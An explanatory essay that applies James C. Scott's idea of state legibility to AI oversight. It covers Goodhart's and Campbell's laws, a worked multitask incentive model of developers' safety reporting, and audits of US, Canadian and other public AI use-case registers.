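# Making AI visible to governments: what registers, compute reporting, model cards and usage tracking reveal, distort and cost

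## What does it mean to make something legible to a state?

In political science, something is legible to a state once someone has simplified it into standard categories that a distant official can read, count and compare. Surnames, street addresses and census tables make a population legible in this way. Governments now want something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). To oversee it, officials need to know which systems exist, who built them, how capable they are and what people do with them, so they ask for registers, reports and standard documents.

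The political scientist James C. Scott, who worked mostly on peasant societies in Southeast Asia, gave "legible" its present meaning. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he recalls first asking why states so often seemed hostile to people who move around. He came to see the campaigns to settle nomads and hill farmers as part of a much larger effort to rearrange societies so that officials could tax them, raise soldiers from them and head off revolts. He compares official records to abridged maps, which show only the parts of life that interest the official. All maps leave things out, and this is harmless enough in itself, but officials also have the power to make society look more like the map.

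### Trees, fields and names

Scott's opening example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Wood was growing scarce, and officials wanted to know how much timber revenue a forest could yield each year. The old method was to divide a forest into equal plots and fell one each year, which worked badly because the plots held very unequal amounts of good timber. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann instead tried counting the trees in a sample plot. His assistants walked through it abreast, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftovers gave the count. Mathematicians then calculated the volume of saleable wood in a standard tree of each size, the *Normalbaum*. A forester could use the resulting tables to estimate the stock, growth and yield of a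 whole forest from his desk.

The tables recorded only commercial wood, but peasants also fed leaves to their cattle, made medicine from bark and resin from sap, and grazed animals under the trees. At first these uses disappeared only on paper. Then the foresters began to grow forests that matched the tables. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species (often to one, with Norway spruce the favourite) and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. This was an immediate disaster for the peasants, but for the owners it was a triumph that lasted about as long as the first crop of trees, which could be eighty years. Foresters elsewhere in Europe, in British India and in the United States took up the German model.

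The second crop grew worse. The first spruces had apparently been living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and with the dead wood and litter gone, nothing replenished it. Pests that specialise in spruce multiplied, and storms flattened stands in which every tree was the same age. Scott quotes an estimate of a 20 to 30 percent loss of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters responded by putting up nest boxes and importing ant colonies, which local schoolchildren tended. Scott also says that Germans coined the word *Waldsterben*, "forest death", for the worst cases. But the word became known worldwide as a name for forest damage from air pollution, according to the Environment & Society Portal's summary of a history by Martin Bemmann.

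Land was harder to record than forests because taxpayers could mislead officials. Early modern states mostly taxed whole communities, whose leaders had good reason to understate their acreage and exaggerate their storm damage. States responded with the cadastral map, a survey of landholdings in which each numbered lot matches a register entry naming the person who owes the tax. Officials wanted very little from the map beyond this link between lot and taxpayer.

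To show what such a map leaves out, Scott describes a composite village based on his reading and fieldwork. Families there have the right to farm certain strips, for certain crops, in the main season only. Every seven years the village redistributes the strips according to family size, and after each harvest anyone may graze animals on them. When a storm fells a tree, the family that planted it gets the trunk, the neighbours get the branches, and any poor villager may carry off the twigs. A register with one owner per lot cannot record these arrangements. Lawmakers in Napoleonic France considered a rural code that would record local practice as it stood, but abandoned the idea. States usually changed the villages instead, by imposing individual ownership that fitted the map.

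The results went well beyond taxation. In India, the British "permanent settlement" turned the people who paid the land tax into full owners, and millions of cultivators and labourers lost customary rights. In the Mekong Delta, Vietnamese clerks who understood the French paperwork sometimes became landlords of entire villages. France taxed doors and windows from the 1790s until 1917. An assessor could estimate the size of a house by counting its openings from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott says the damage to rural health lasted more than a century. Such a change in behaviour caused by measurement is called reactivity. People could also comply only on paper. Under the Russian land reforms before the First World War, some farmers registered a consolidated farm but kept working their scattered strips.

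Surnames let officials find the same person twice. A medieval English tax collector might face a population in which 90 percent of the men shared six first names, though their neighbours could easily tell them apart. Scott stresses in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), a short restatement of the book, that local names are precise for locals, while state names exist to guide an official "stranger" through many places at once. Fixed names came later in places officials seldom visited. In Florence's attempted census of 1427, a third of households in the city gave a second name of some kind, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside.

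In November 1849, Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, decreed that Filipinos take surnames from an official catalogue. His officials handed out its pages town by town, so in some places everyone received a name beginning with the same letter. Teachers had to stop pupils using any other name, and officials and priests had to refuse documents that used one. Clavería expected the new lists of taxpayers to cost up to 20,000 pesos and to bring in at least 100,000 a year. But clerks rarely wrote down people's old names, so, as Scott notes, officials struggled to trace property or tax payments back past the change. A census in 1872 failed completely. By the twentieth century, however, the great majority of Filipinos had surnames from the catalogue.

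The procedure is much the same in each case. An official chooses a unit (a size class, a lot, a surname), files every tree or person under it, and adds up the entries to get facts that nobody had before. These facts are written, standardised and static, and cover only what the official set out to learn.

### Four conditions for disaster

Scott distinguishes the examples above from disasters such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers. He argues that a full disaster needs four things together. The first is administrative simplification, the subject of those examples. The second is high modernism, a strong confidence that planners can redesign society from above on scientific lines. The third is an authoritarian state willing and able to coerce people into the design, and the fourth is a society too weak to resist it. He calls the simplifications, taken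 alone, "the unremarkable tools of modern statecraft". Even high modernism could spur useful reform where planners had to bargain with organised citizens.

Tanzania shows that Scott's conditions are matters of degree. Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government moved about five million farmers and their families into new villages, where officials could supply schools and clinics and also collect taxes. Many farmers ended up on poor soil, too far from their fields to guard the crops, and crowding spread cholera. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999) points to Scott's qualification that the scheme was less destructive than it might have been because the state was fairly weak and peasants fled, smuggled and dragged their feet. Simplification is only one of Scott's four conditions, so anyone who cites him against a new government register just because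 it simplifies leaves out most of his argument.

Coercion explains why such plans hurt people, but not why they also failed at their own aims, such as growing more food. Scott's explanation is metis, his Greek term for practical, local knowledge that people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. A captain who can cross an ocean hands the ship to a local pilot at the harbour mouth, because the pilot knows that harbour's currents and sandbars. In a long dispute at the equipment maker Caterpillar, workers slowed production by following the engineers' official procedures and dropping the quicker methods they had worked out. Formal systems depend on this knowledge without recording it, so a planner who suppresses it damages the plan. Scott denies being sentimental about tradition, and his composite village includes a harsh custom that supports him. In a severe famine, women who have married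 in but have no children yet get no food and must go back to where they were born.

### What the critics say

The most useful criticism of the book is the economist Paul Seabright's *The Aestheticising Vice* (London Review of Books, 1999). He thinks Scott treats two stories as one. The good one is about planners who mistook visual neatness for success, such as the Ethiopian officials who made a farmer move a well-built house some twenty feet to line it up with its row. The other is that all systematic plans based on simplification are bound to fail. Seabright calls this a truism if "fail" means falling short of the keenest supporters' hopes. If it means that people would have done better not to try, he thinks it needs evidence, and he accuses Scott of supplying only hints, mainly by listing modern scientific agriculture alongside Soviet collectivisation. He makes a similar point about medicine,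 attributing the dramatic fall in infant mortality almost entirely to modern hygiene and public health replacing folk practices, which in some poor countries still included cutting umbilical cords with dirty sickles.

Seabright also complains that Scott never says whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry, and this objection is sound. The 20 to 30 percent loss compares later spruce with earlier spruce, not with the old mixed forest, which by Scott's own account was already badly degraded and short of wood when the counting began. No figure in the story covers what the peasants lost. The story therefore supports the claim that simplification can do harm that appears very late and in places where nobody is measuring, but it cannot show that the foresters should have left the trees uncounted.

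Scott's book already answers part of this criticism. He says he is not making a blanket case against planning or bureaucracy, and he concedes that legibility makes public health and welfare possible. The Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta used a network of sample hospitals to identify Legionnaires' disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS. A state also has to be able to locate its people to vaccinate them all. Scott contrasts these benefits with a map that Amsterdam's statistics office produced in May 1941, under Nazi occupation, with one dot for every ten Jews. The map drew on the population and business registers, and it guided the round-ups that led to the deportation of sixty-five thousand people. He observes that the same information could in principle have been used to feed them. Seabright acknowledges these careful qualifications but finds them too rare to balance the lament around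 them. They matter a good deal for using the book today, because they shift attention from the information to who holds it.

DeLong also objects that Scott opened with a German failure when he could have chosen English farming, where systematic experiment taught people how to rotate crops and keep land fertile. That is a fair worry about any book built from case studies of disaster. DeLong's other objection is that Scott barely acknowledges the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had argued decades earlier that central planners can never gather the scattered knowledge of people on the spot. But Scott differs from Hayek more than DeLong allows, because he rejects the conclusion that markets should take over. He says large firms impose grids and uniformity too, although for them simplification has to be profitable.

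DeLong points out in *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010) that a state that cannot see society cannot protect people from bandits or local bosses. Some of the best evidence for this is in Scott's own chapter on weights and measures. French lords who could not openly raise feudal dues enlarged the basket used to collect them by about a third between 1674 and 1716. Just before the Revolution, it was the commoners who wanted legibility: they consistently asked for equal measures in their lists of grievances, while the clergy and nobility did not mention the issue in theirs.

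Replying to Scott in Cato Unbound's *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (2010), the economist Donald Boudreaux accepts that standard names destroy useful local knowledge, but adds that they let people coordinate with far more strangers, above all in trade. Levy (2010), in another reply, *Letters Department*, warns against reading Scott's book as a story about ignorant planners, because the planners in it reshape society until they can know it, and to a considerable extent they learn what their administrative purposes require.

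### From villages to AI companies

Writers on technology took up Scott's idea well before governments began drafting rules for AI. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, treats the backlash against large technology companies as a symptom of growing legibility. His *Seeing (Platforms) Like a State* (2021) offers Scott's lessons to both the platforms and the governments that regulate them. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, cites a 2019 Pew survey about the categories that Facebook assigned to users for advertising. In that survey, 13 percent of users said their categories described them very accurately, 46 percent said somewhat accurately, and 27 percent felt misrepresented. Facebook had assigned no categories to another 11 percent.

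*Learning Like a State* (Fourcade and Gordon, 2020) argues that a state with enough data and machine learning no longer needs to simplify society in order to read it, because software can find categories in the data after the fact. Fourcade and Gordon add that private firms have designed many of the categories through which states now understand the world, and they expect a state that works this way to be harder to hold to account. They propose instead "seeing like a citizen", in which the people affected decide what officials should measure and why. Rinehart's figures suggest some caution about how well the new methods read people, and most of the reporting tools that governments want for AI still use the older method of forms with fields to fill in.

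The words "model", "training" and "deployment" come up constantly in those forms. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which no programmer writes by hand. Training sets these parameters. A computer repeatedly runs the model on huge quantities of text or other data, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters slightly. Deployment means putting the model to use, whether in a public product or only inside the company that made it. The main reporting tools apply at different points in this sequence.

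- A register, or inventory, is an official list of AI systems, models or agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), with set fields for each entry. Some registers cover what public agencies use, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued for registering companies' models as well.
- Compute reporting requires a developer to state how many arithmetic operations went into training a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and a law may treat models above a certain total differently.
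- A model card, or system card, is a standard document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, tests, limits and risks.
- An incident report tells an authority about a failure, a security breach or a harm after it has happened.
- Usage tracking is the collection of data on who uses AI systems and for what, either person by person or in totals.

Some of the old examples apply easily to AI. A training-compute total, like a count of windows, is an easily measured outward sign of a quality that officials cannot inspect directly. Usage tracking is close to a population register and carries the risk of misuse that the Amsterdam map illustrates. But the analogy is weak in at least two ways.

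The first is the party under observation. Scott's peasants were poor, often illiterate, and faced a state with surveyors and soldiers. A leading AI developer has lawyers, money and a far better understanding of its own models than any ministry. When such a company faces an elected government, two of the four conditions for disaster, a coercive state and a society too weak to resist, seem unlikely. The company more closely resembles the "local tracker" in Scott's book. Before there were uniform measures, the French crown depended on nobles and clergy to tell it what was happening in the provinces, and they took full advantage. An official who learns about a model mainly from the developer's own filings depends on the developer in much the same way. The more likely failure is then that the developer shapes the official's picture to suit itself, while a form that omits its engineers' metis,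 or practical knowledge, poses little threat to that knowledge. This holds less well for small developers, and hardly at all for ordinary users whose conversations a tracking scheme might cover.

The other weakness is that records go out of date, and AI changes faster than land or forests. Scott compares the cadastral map to a still photograph of the current in a river, because owners die, sell and subdivide while the map stays the same. But fields stay in place, and a spruce takes eighty years to grow. AI developers replace or alter their models within months, and they can copy a model or move it to computers in another country without anyone noticing. German foresters needed about a century to find out what was wrong with their categories, even though forests change slowly. An official who relies on an annual reporting form for AI may be applying last year's categories to models that their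 developers have already withdrawn.

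## How does a reporting rule change the thing it reports on?

A reporting scheme can fail in four ways. Its categories can omit what matters, the people reporting can tailor their behavior to what is measured, the activity can move outside what the rule covers, and whoever receives the information can misuse it. Each failure leaves different evidence, and fixing one can make another worse.

### Telling the failures apart

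The German foresters' tables failed because of what they left out, even before anyone replanted a forest to match them. Coyle (2022) gives a more recent example in *Socializing Data*. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, leaves out household work and nature because its designers defined both as outside the economy. Coyle adds that official categories fit worst where an industry is innovating, because innovators combine things in ways no statistician expected. But finding a gap proves little by itself. Someone has to examine a few cases closely by other means, such as fieldwork or an audit, and show that an official who knew the missing facts would have decided differently.

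When people work to a measure, they raise the reported figure and sacrifice what it was meant to measure. The best evidence of this comes from comparing the figure with a second measure that nobody has a reason to manipulate. If pupils improve on the test that decides their teachers' pay but not on another test of the same subject, the teachers have probably taught to the test.

Displacement is the movement of an activity to a place, form or actor outside the rule. It is harder to see from the reports themselves, because reported activity falls whether people moved the activity or stopped it. An investigator therefore needs figures from outside the rule's scope, from before and after the rule began. Displacement is easier to detect when a rule starts at a threshold, because people who adjust to stay under the threshold leave an unusual number of cases just below it, a pattern economists call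 bunching.

Records can be misused even when they are perfect. The Amsterdam map of 1941 did more harm because it was accurate. Coyle gives the example of the East German secret police, the Stasi, whose files made citizens transparent to the state even though formal regulations controlled access to the files. Checking the quality of the records will not reveal this kind of misuse. Outsiders need to trace who asked for the information and what they did next, which is possible only if somebody logs the requests.

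Adding a field to the form to capture omitted information makes the form more work to complete, which gives people more reason to move out of the rule's scope. It also leaves more information on file that a later government could misuse.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two famous "laws" from the 1970s deal with what happens when a measure is used as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart (1984) reviewed Britain's troubled experience with the system of monetary control it adopted in 1971 in *Problems of Monetary Management*. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which first published the paper after a 1975 conference in Sydney, identifies it as the origin of Goodhart's law. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the law as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele explains that the regularity may have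 been genuine, but it depended on the institutions of the time, and the new policy changes them.

Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018) that each central bank had targeted the measure of the money supply with the steadiest relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the worst breakdown was in the measure the central bank had chosen. He calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it the form that most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger because it drops his word "tend". Unlike the popular version, Goodhart's account also covers officials, who want to show success once they have set a target and so may overlook manipulation they have noticed.

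The American psychologist Donald Campbell's law is broader. He argued that the more people use a number about society to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the pressure on American police forces to raise the share of crimes they solved. Some officers put off recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many confessed to crimes they had not committed.

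Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People distrusted the vote counts despite elaborate precautions against fraud, but trusted the census, which had few precautions. He thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. If he was right, officials face an awkward choice, because a report is most reliable when little depends on it.

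### Law schools and their rankings

This pressure can also come from outside government. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has no power over American law schools, but it ranks them every year, partly on the test scores of their new students. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school staff about the effects and made the rankings a standard example of reactivity. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high scores. Some also tried to improve their figures without improving the school, for example by giving temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates.

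Interviews can show what people did, but they are a poor guide to how much it mattered. Data on American law schools from 1996 to 2003 show that a school's rank had significant effects on where students applied and whom schools admitted. For some schools the ranking could become self-fulfilling, because a school that slips attracts weaker applicants, which lowers its average scores and holds down its rank the next year.

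A second measure of quality would not reveal this loop, because the school's new students do have lower scores than before. The ranking became more accurate because it changed the school. To detect this effect, a researcher would have to follow schools that were similar at first but happened to receive different ranks.

### A developer with two tasks

Officials cannot judge from examples like these how much harm to expect, or when a rule is worth having anyway. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a way to think about both questions, starting from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. The paper shows mathematically when the opponents are right.

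A small version of their argument fits an AI developer that does two kinds of safety work. Some of it appears in reports, such as running a standard test. The rest does not, such as following up an odd result that no form asks about. Call the effort on reported work e₁ and the effort on unreported work e₂. The developer has its own reasons to do both, and values each unit of either at 1. Each unit of reported work also earns a reward r, which could be a regulator's approval or good publicity. The cost of the effort is

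(e₁² + e₂²)/2 + 0.5e₁e₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of work more expensive than the one before. The last term makes each kind of work more expensive the more the developer does of the other, since both need the same people and hours.

The developer adds effort until the next bit costs as much as it brings in. For reported work this means e₁ + 0.5e₂ = 1 + r, and for unreported work it means e₂ + 0.5e₁ = 1. Solving the two equations together gives

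e₁ = (2 + 4r)/3 and e₂ = (2 − 2r)/3

Without a reward, reported and unreported work are both 0.67. A reward of 0.5 raises reported work to 1.33 and cuts unreported work to 0.33. At a reward of 1, unreported work stops. Whether the public gains depends on how valuable the lost work was. The last three columns of the table give the total value of the developer's work to the public, counting each unit of reported work as 1 and each unit of unreported work as 1, 2 or 3.

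| Reward r | Reported work e₁ | Unreported work e₂ | Total if unreported is worth 1 | Total if worth 2 | Total if worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The reward adds two units of reported work for every unit of unreported work it displaces, so the rule helps unless a unit of unreported work is worth more than twice a unit of reported work. That condition is fairly hard to meet, and anyone who rejects a reporting rule by citing Goodhart's law ought to show why it is met.

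This threshold depends on the 0.5 in the cost formula, which represents how strongly the two kinds of work compete. If the figure rises to 0.9, even a small reward does harm once unreported work is worth about 1.1 times as much as reported work. If it is 0, the two don't compete, and the reward takes nothing away from unreported work. These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI safety work.

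Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the same condition in a more general form and conclude that it can be best to offer no reward for a useful task, even when the measure of that task is perfectly reliable. More accurate reports on e₁ do not protect e₂. Holmstrom and Milgrom also examine a harder case, in which nobody can measure a home builder's care and attention to detail, but the whole job is worthless without them. If care and speed compete for the same hours, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time.

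Incentives at fast-food chains fit this reasoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90 percent of sales before their other costs, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus based on sales or profit. They argue that a large bonus would lead a manager to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant someone else owns.

The arithmetic also depends on the reported work being useful. In Texarkana, a school programme paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Such work is worth nothing to the public, so any useful teaching it displaces is a pure loss. When e₁ is worth nothing, even a small reward for it does harm.

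### Inspection, reputation and learning

An outside evaluator exposed the contractors in Texarkana, and inspection is the most important thing missing from the two-task example. Suppose inspectors visit the developer and reward the unreported work they find. With r at 0.5, an expected reward of only 0.25 per unit would bring unreported work back to 0.67, while reported work would stay well above its old level, at 1.17. Inspectors could provide that expected reward by finding half of the unreported work and rewarding it at the full rate. But they would have to be able to recognise good safety work, a judgement officials don't have to make when they rely on a form.

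A company might also divide the work between people. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend grouping the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that nobody neglects the second kind to earn a bonus for the first. A developer could assign its reporting to a compliance team instead of its researchers. This protects the researchers' time but not their budget, because the same executives fund both teams.

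Concern for reputation only partly protects against this problem. A developer that expects to lose customers after a serious failure has more reason to do unreported work and so starts out doing more of it, but in the example the reward for reporting still reduces that work by the same amount. If customers judge developers by their published reports, reputation becomes part of r and makes the problem worse, as it did for the law schools.

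People can also learn from writing reports. A company that has to list all its AI systems may find some that its managers had forgotten, and then look after them better. In that case each kind of work makes the other easier, and the 0.5 in the cost formula should be negative. With −0.5, a reward of 0.5 raises unreported work from 2 to 2.33. Reported work seems more likely to compete with unreported work when a form requires a polished score, and more likely to help it when the company has to find out something it did not know.

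### French firms with 49 employees

The developer in the example cannot avoid the rule. Real rules often start at a threshold, so some of those affected can avoid them by staying below it. In France, many labour laws, including the duty to set up a works council, applied to firms with 50 or more employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this threshold to estimate what the laws cost, with data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007.

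The study builds on an older economic model in which more capable managers run larger firms. Without the laws that take effect at 50 employees, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. With them, a firm that would have grown to 52 employees may do better to stop at 49, while a firm that would grow to 500 accepts the cost and keeps growing. This produces a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a dip just above. A larger bulge and dip imply that firms are willing to give up more to avoid the laws.

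Garicano and colleagues estimate that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4 percent of GDP given how rigid French wages are, but at 1.3 percent if wages could adjust freely. The loss is less well established than the bunching because its size depends so much on an assumption about wages.

Even clear bunching below a threshold doesn't show whether firms hired fewer people (displacement) or reported fewer than they had (false reporting). Telling the two apart takes a separate source for the same headcount, such as payroll records. The French laws also imposed duties much heavier than filling in a form. A rule that requires only a report should cause less bunching, unless firms expect heavier duties to follow.

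An official might look for AI models trained just below a compute threshold. The French economists had enough firms to draw a smooth curve and see where it broke, but very few companies train the largest AI models, so one model just under the threshold could be there by chance. The official would need other evidence, such as planning documents or staff testimony, to learn why the developer stopped there.

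## Do public registers show how governments use AI?

A US federal agency can avoid the hardest questions about one of its AI systems by changing a single answer on a form. That is easier than keeping staff below 50, as French firms did to avoid labour laws that apply from that size. The agency's answers go into the Federal AI Use Case Inventory, a public list in which each entry describes one use of AI. A presidential order of December 2020 told agencies to publish such lists, and Congress put the requirement into law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the questions and publishes the combined answers.

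The combined list had 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, but these totals are a poor measure of how fast the government is taking up AI. Some of the growth comes from agencies listing older projects late. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, identifies 43 AI projects that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) started before August 2022 but did not add to its internal list until 2023 or later. Definitions also changed, so agencies had to include every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024.

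### Matching entries across years

In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) tried to follow individual AI uses from one release of the inventories to the next. This was difficult because the 2024 file had no identification numbers and the other two files used different formats for theirs. They first linked entries with the same or nearly the same title. For the rest, they gave every possible pair within an agency a similarity score, with 72 percent of the weight on the title, 20 percent on the description and 8 percent on the office responsible. An algorithm picked the best set of one-to-one pairs, and Das checked the plausible ones by hand, rejecting matches such as "Climate Change Assessment Tool" with "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

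This produced 1,332 matched pairs of entries from 2024 and 2025, covering about 62 percent of the 2024 entries, and 150 uses that appear in all three releases. An unmatched entry might describe a project that ended or one that an agency renamed too heavily to match. The results therefore leave out any use whose entry an agency completely rewrote, although a suspicious reader would most want to see those uses.

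OMB changed the form each year, from 10 fields to 62 and then 36. The 2025 version dropped a question about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. It also moved common commercial products to a separate file, where agencies didn't have to describe the data a product handled or say who oversaw it. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot. But agencies left fewer required answers blank. The share that didn't say who had developed a system fell from about 20 percent to under 3 percent.

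Because of these changes, Das and colleagues compared only answers that the rules required in both years. On four such questions, the Department of Justice supplied 89 percent of the answers that appeared for the first time in 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 84 percent of those that disappeared. Justice had left the question about personal data blank in every 2024 entry that required an answer, but left none blank in 2025. At Veterans Affairs, the number of blanks rose to 159 in 2025. The department had once listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in detail, including patients' diagnoses, medications and social history, but later submitted an entry with no description. Such large changes in two departments probably reflect who filled in the forms more than any change in the AI.

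### Changing the label

In 2024, agencies stated whether each use affected people's rights, their safety, both or neither. For 2025, OMB merged these categories into a single "high-impact" class. Agencies had to answer questions about testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals only for high-impact uses already in operation, and each agency decided which of its uses were high-impact.

Das and colleagues matched 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 to their 2025 entries. In 2025, agencies no longer classed 44 of them, about one in six, as high-impact. They put 16 in a category for uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that the agency has decided are not, which requires a written reason. They classed the other 28 as "not high-impact", which requires no reason, and gave none for 18 of them. The written reasons are often not much more informative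 than no reason. All 32 Justice Department entries in the category that requires a reason use the same sentence, which restates OMB's definition and adds that the use doesn't meet it.

Reclassification may well be correct, and agencies also moved 13 uses up from "neither" into the high-impact class. But some of the downgrades are hard to defend. The Justice Department described the outputs of LexisNexis Accurint in identical words in both years, yet moved the tool out of the top class. As a result, the department no longer had to answer a question about impact assessment that it had left blank in 2024. Two offices within the department listed PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, and only one of them called it high-impact. Das and colleagues don't test whether agencies were more likely to downgrade the uses whose safeguards they had failed to report, a comparison that would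 help to separate avoidance from honest correction.

In April 2025 OMB told agencies to stop any high-impact AI use that still lacked the required safeguards on 3 April 2026. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted a revised inventory in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, had earlier reported that its licence-plate reader went into operation in September 2025. In the revised inventory, ICE moved the tool back to "pilot", a stage largely exempt from the safeguards, and deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had been "in-progress". ICE gave no reason for the changes, but they look like a way to avoid the safeguards.

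Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers and also deleted its safeguard answers. In this case the agency had already filled them in, so saving paperwork can't explain the deletion. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained to FedScoop that the decision needing the most explanation "is the one that comes with the least".

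### Hurricane Score

ICE began using a tool called Hurricane Score in February 2019. It gave people living in the community during their immigration cases a score from one to five, and a higher score meant ICE thought them more likely to disappear. DHS acknowledged in its entry that a wrong score could make a person's requirements stricter or more lenient.

In the 2024 inventory, DHS named two sources of error, false positives and bias, and reported an established process for contesting an outcome. Das and colleagues found that DHS gave a different account in the 2025 inventory and did not explain the changes. It mentioned only false positives, called the score one factor among many, and no longer listed country of origin among the model's demographic features. It also said the law does not allow appeals.

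Someone comparing the two entries can't tell whether ICE rebuilt the model without country of origin or an official filled in the form differently. Only a rebuilt model would change how the tool treated people. DHS marked Hurricane Score as retired in July 2026. When FedScoop asked, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution could only guess that it hadn't helped in the way ICE intended.

### Registers in other countries

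Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines every entry. Government employees are the intended users of 86 percent of the systems, and the usual stated purpose is to save time or clear a backlog. The entries describe what a system can do and who built it (Microsoft supplied 46). They rarely cover how staff learn to use the system or when staff may overrule it, and many don't mention that it could be wrong.

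The Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Yet its entry has almost nothing on whether officers should treat a match as a hint, a reason to search someone, or an order to search them. Experienced officers presumably have their own ways of judging a weak match, which is the sort of practical knowledge Scott called metis.

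The Canadian form asks for a system's name, purpose, users, status, data and developer, but these gaps arise because it has no separate field for training, error rates or officers' discretion. Das and colleagues could have made more of this, since it means the gaps can't show that departments neglect these things. The form's design doesn't explain why the register doesn't list Chinook by name, however. The immigration department has used this tool to process visa and permit applications, and critics had raised concerns about it for years.

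The omissions in Canada's form are typical. Research reviewed by Das and colleagues found that registers in 72 countries share a core of descriptive fields but seldom cover risks, appeals or outside evaluation. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first city registers in 2020, and a 2024 count for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, found 69 active public repositories of algorithms worldwide. Britain asks public bodies for standard algorithmic transparency records, and the Netherlands has a national algorithm register. Studies of Dutch organisations have found selective disclosure and very uneven management of the entries. Other research reviewed by Das and colleagues found wrongful denials of benefits that a register entry did not reveal.

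### What auditors find when they check

An auditor can compare a register with how an agency actually uses AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the first broad check of the US inventories, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

A more detailed GAO audit of the IRS found that the agency's internal list had 126 active uses in June 2025. The IRS had marked 65 of them as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research, so the public could see fewer than half. GAO found at least one problem in 62 of the entries, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. After staff cuts, the IRS had suspended its quality reviews and begun to accept partial entries, reasoning that a name and a contact were better than nothing. That seems a defensible choice for a smaller team, but it produces a register with little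 detail.

Even the internal list omitted some tools. Several were AI tools that criminal investigators had for gathering information online. Their officials blamed the omission on unclear rules about commercial products, and they also worried about revealing their methods. The IRS had hired the company ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials said they hadn't known that it used AI to do so. Redesigning the form wouldn't fix that problem, because officials can't report AI they don't know about. GAO suggested searching the agency's contracts for signs of AI instead.

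EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that GAO found the required information in the January 2026 DHS inventory, but the entries contained little about how well the immigration tools worked. Auditors who check whether an agency has met the reporting rules may therefore pass an inventory that doesn't give readers enough information to judge the tools.

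### Where objections go

The 2025 US form includes a question about whether an agency consulted the public on a high-impact use. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that official records of such consultation tend to leave out the objections that matter most. An agency decides in advance how it will record public input, typically as meetings held, concerns raised or forms completed. Comments about data security fit these categories, but a demand not to use the system at all does not, so the agency leaves it out of the record or treats it as one more preference to weigh. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", building on Scott, and trace it through 22 documents about three American cases.

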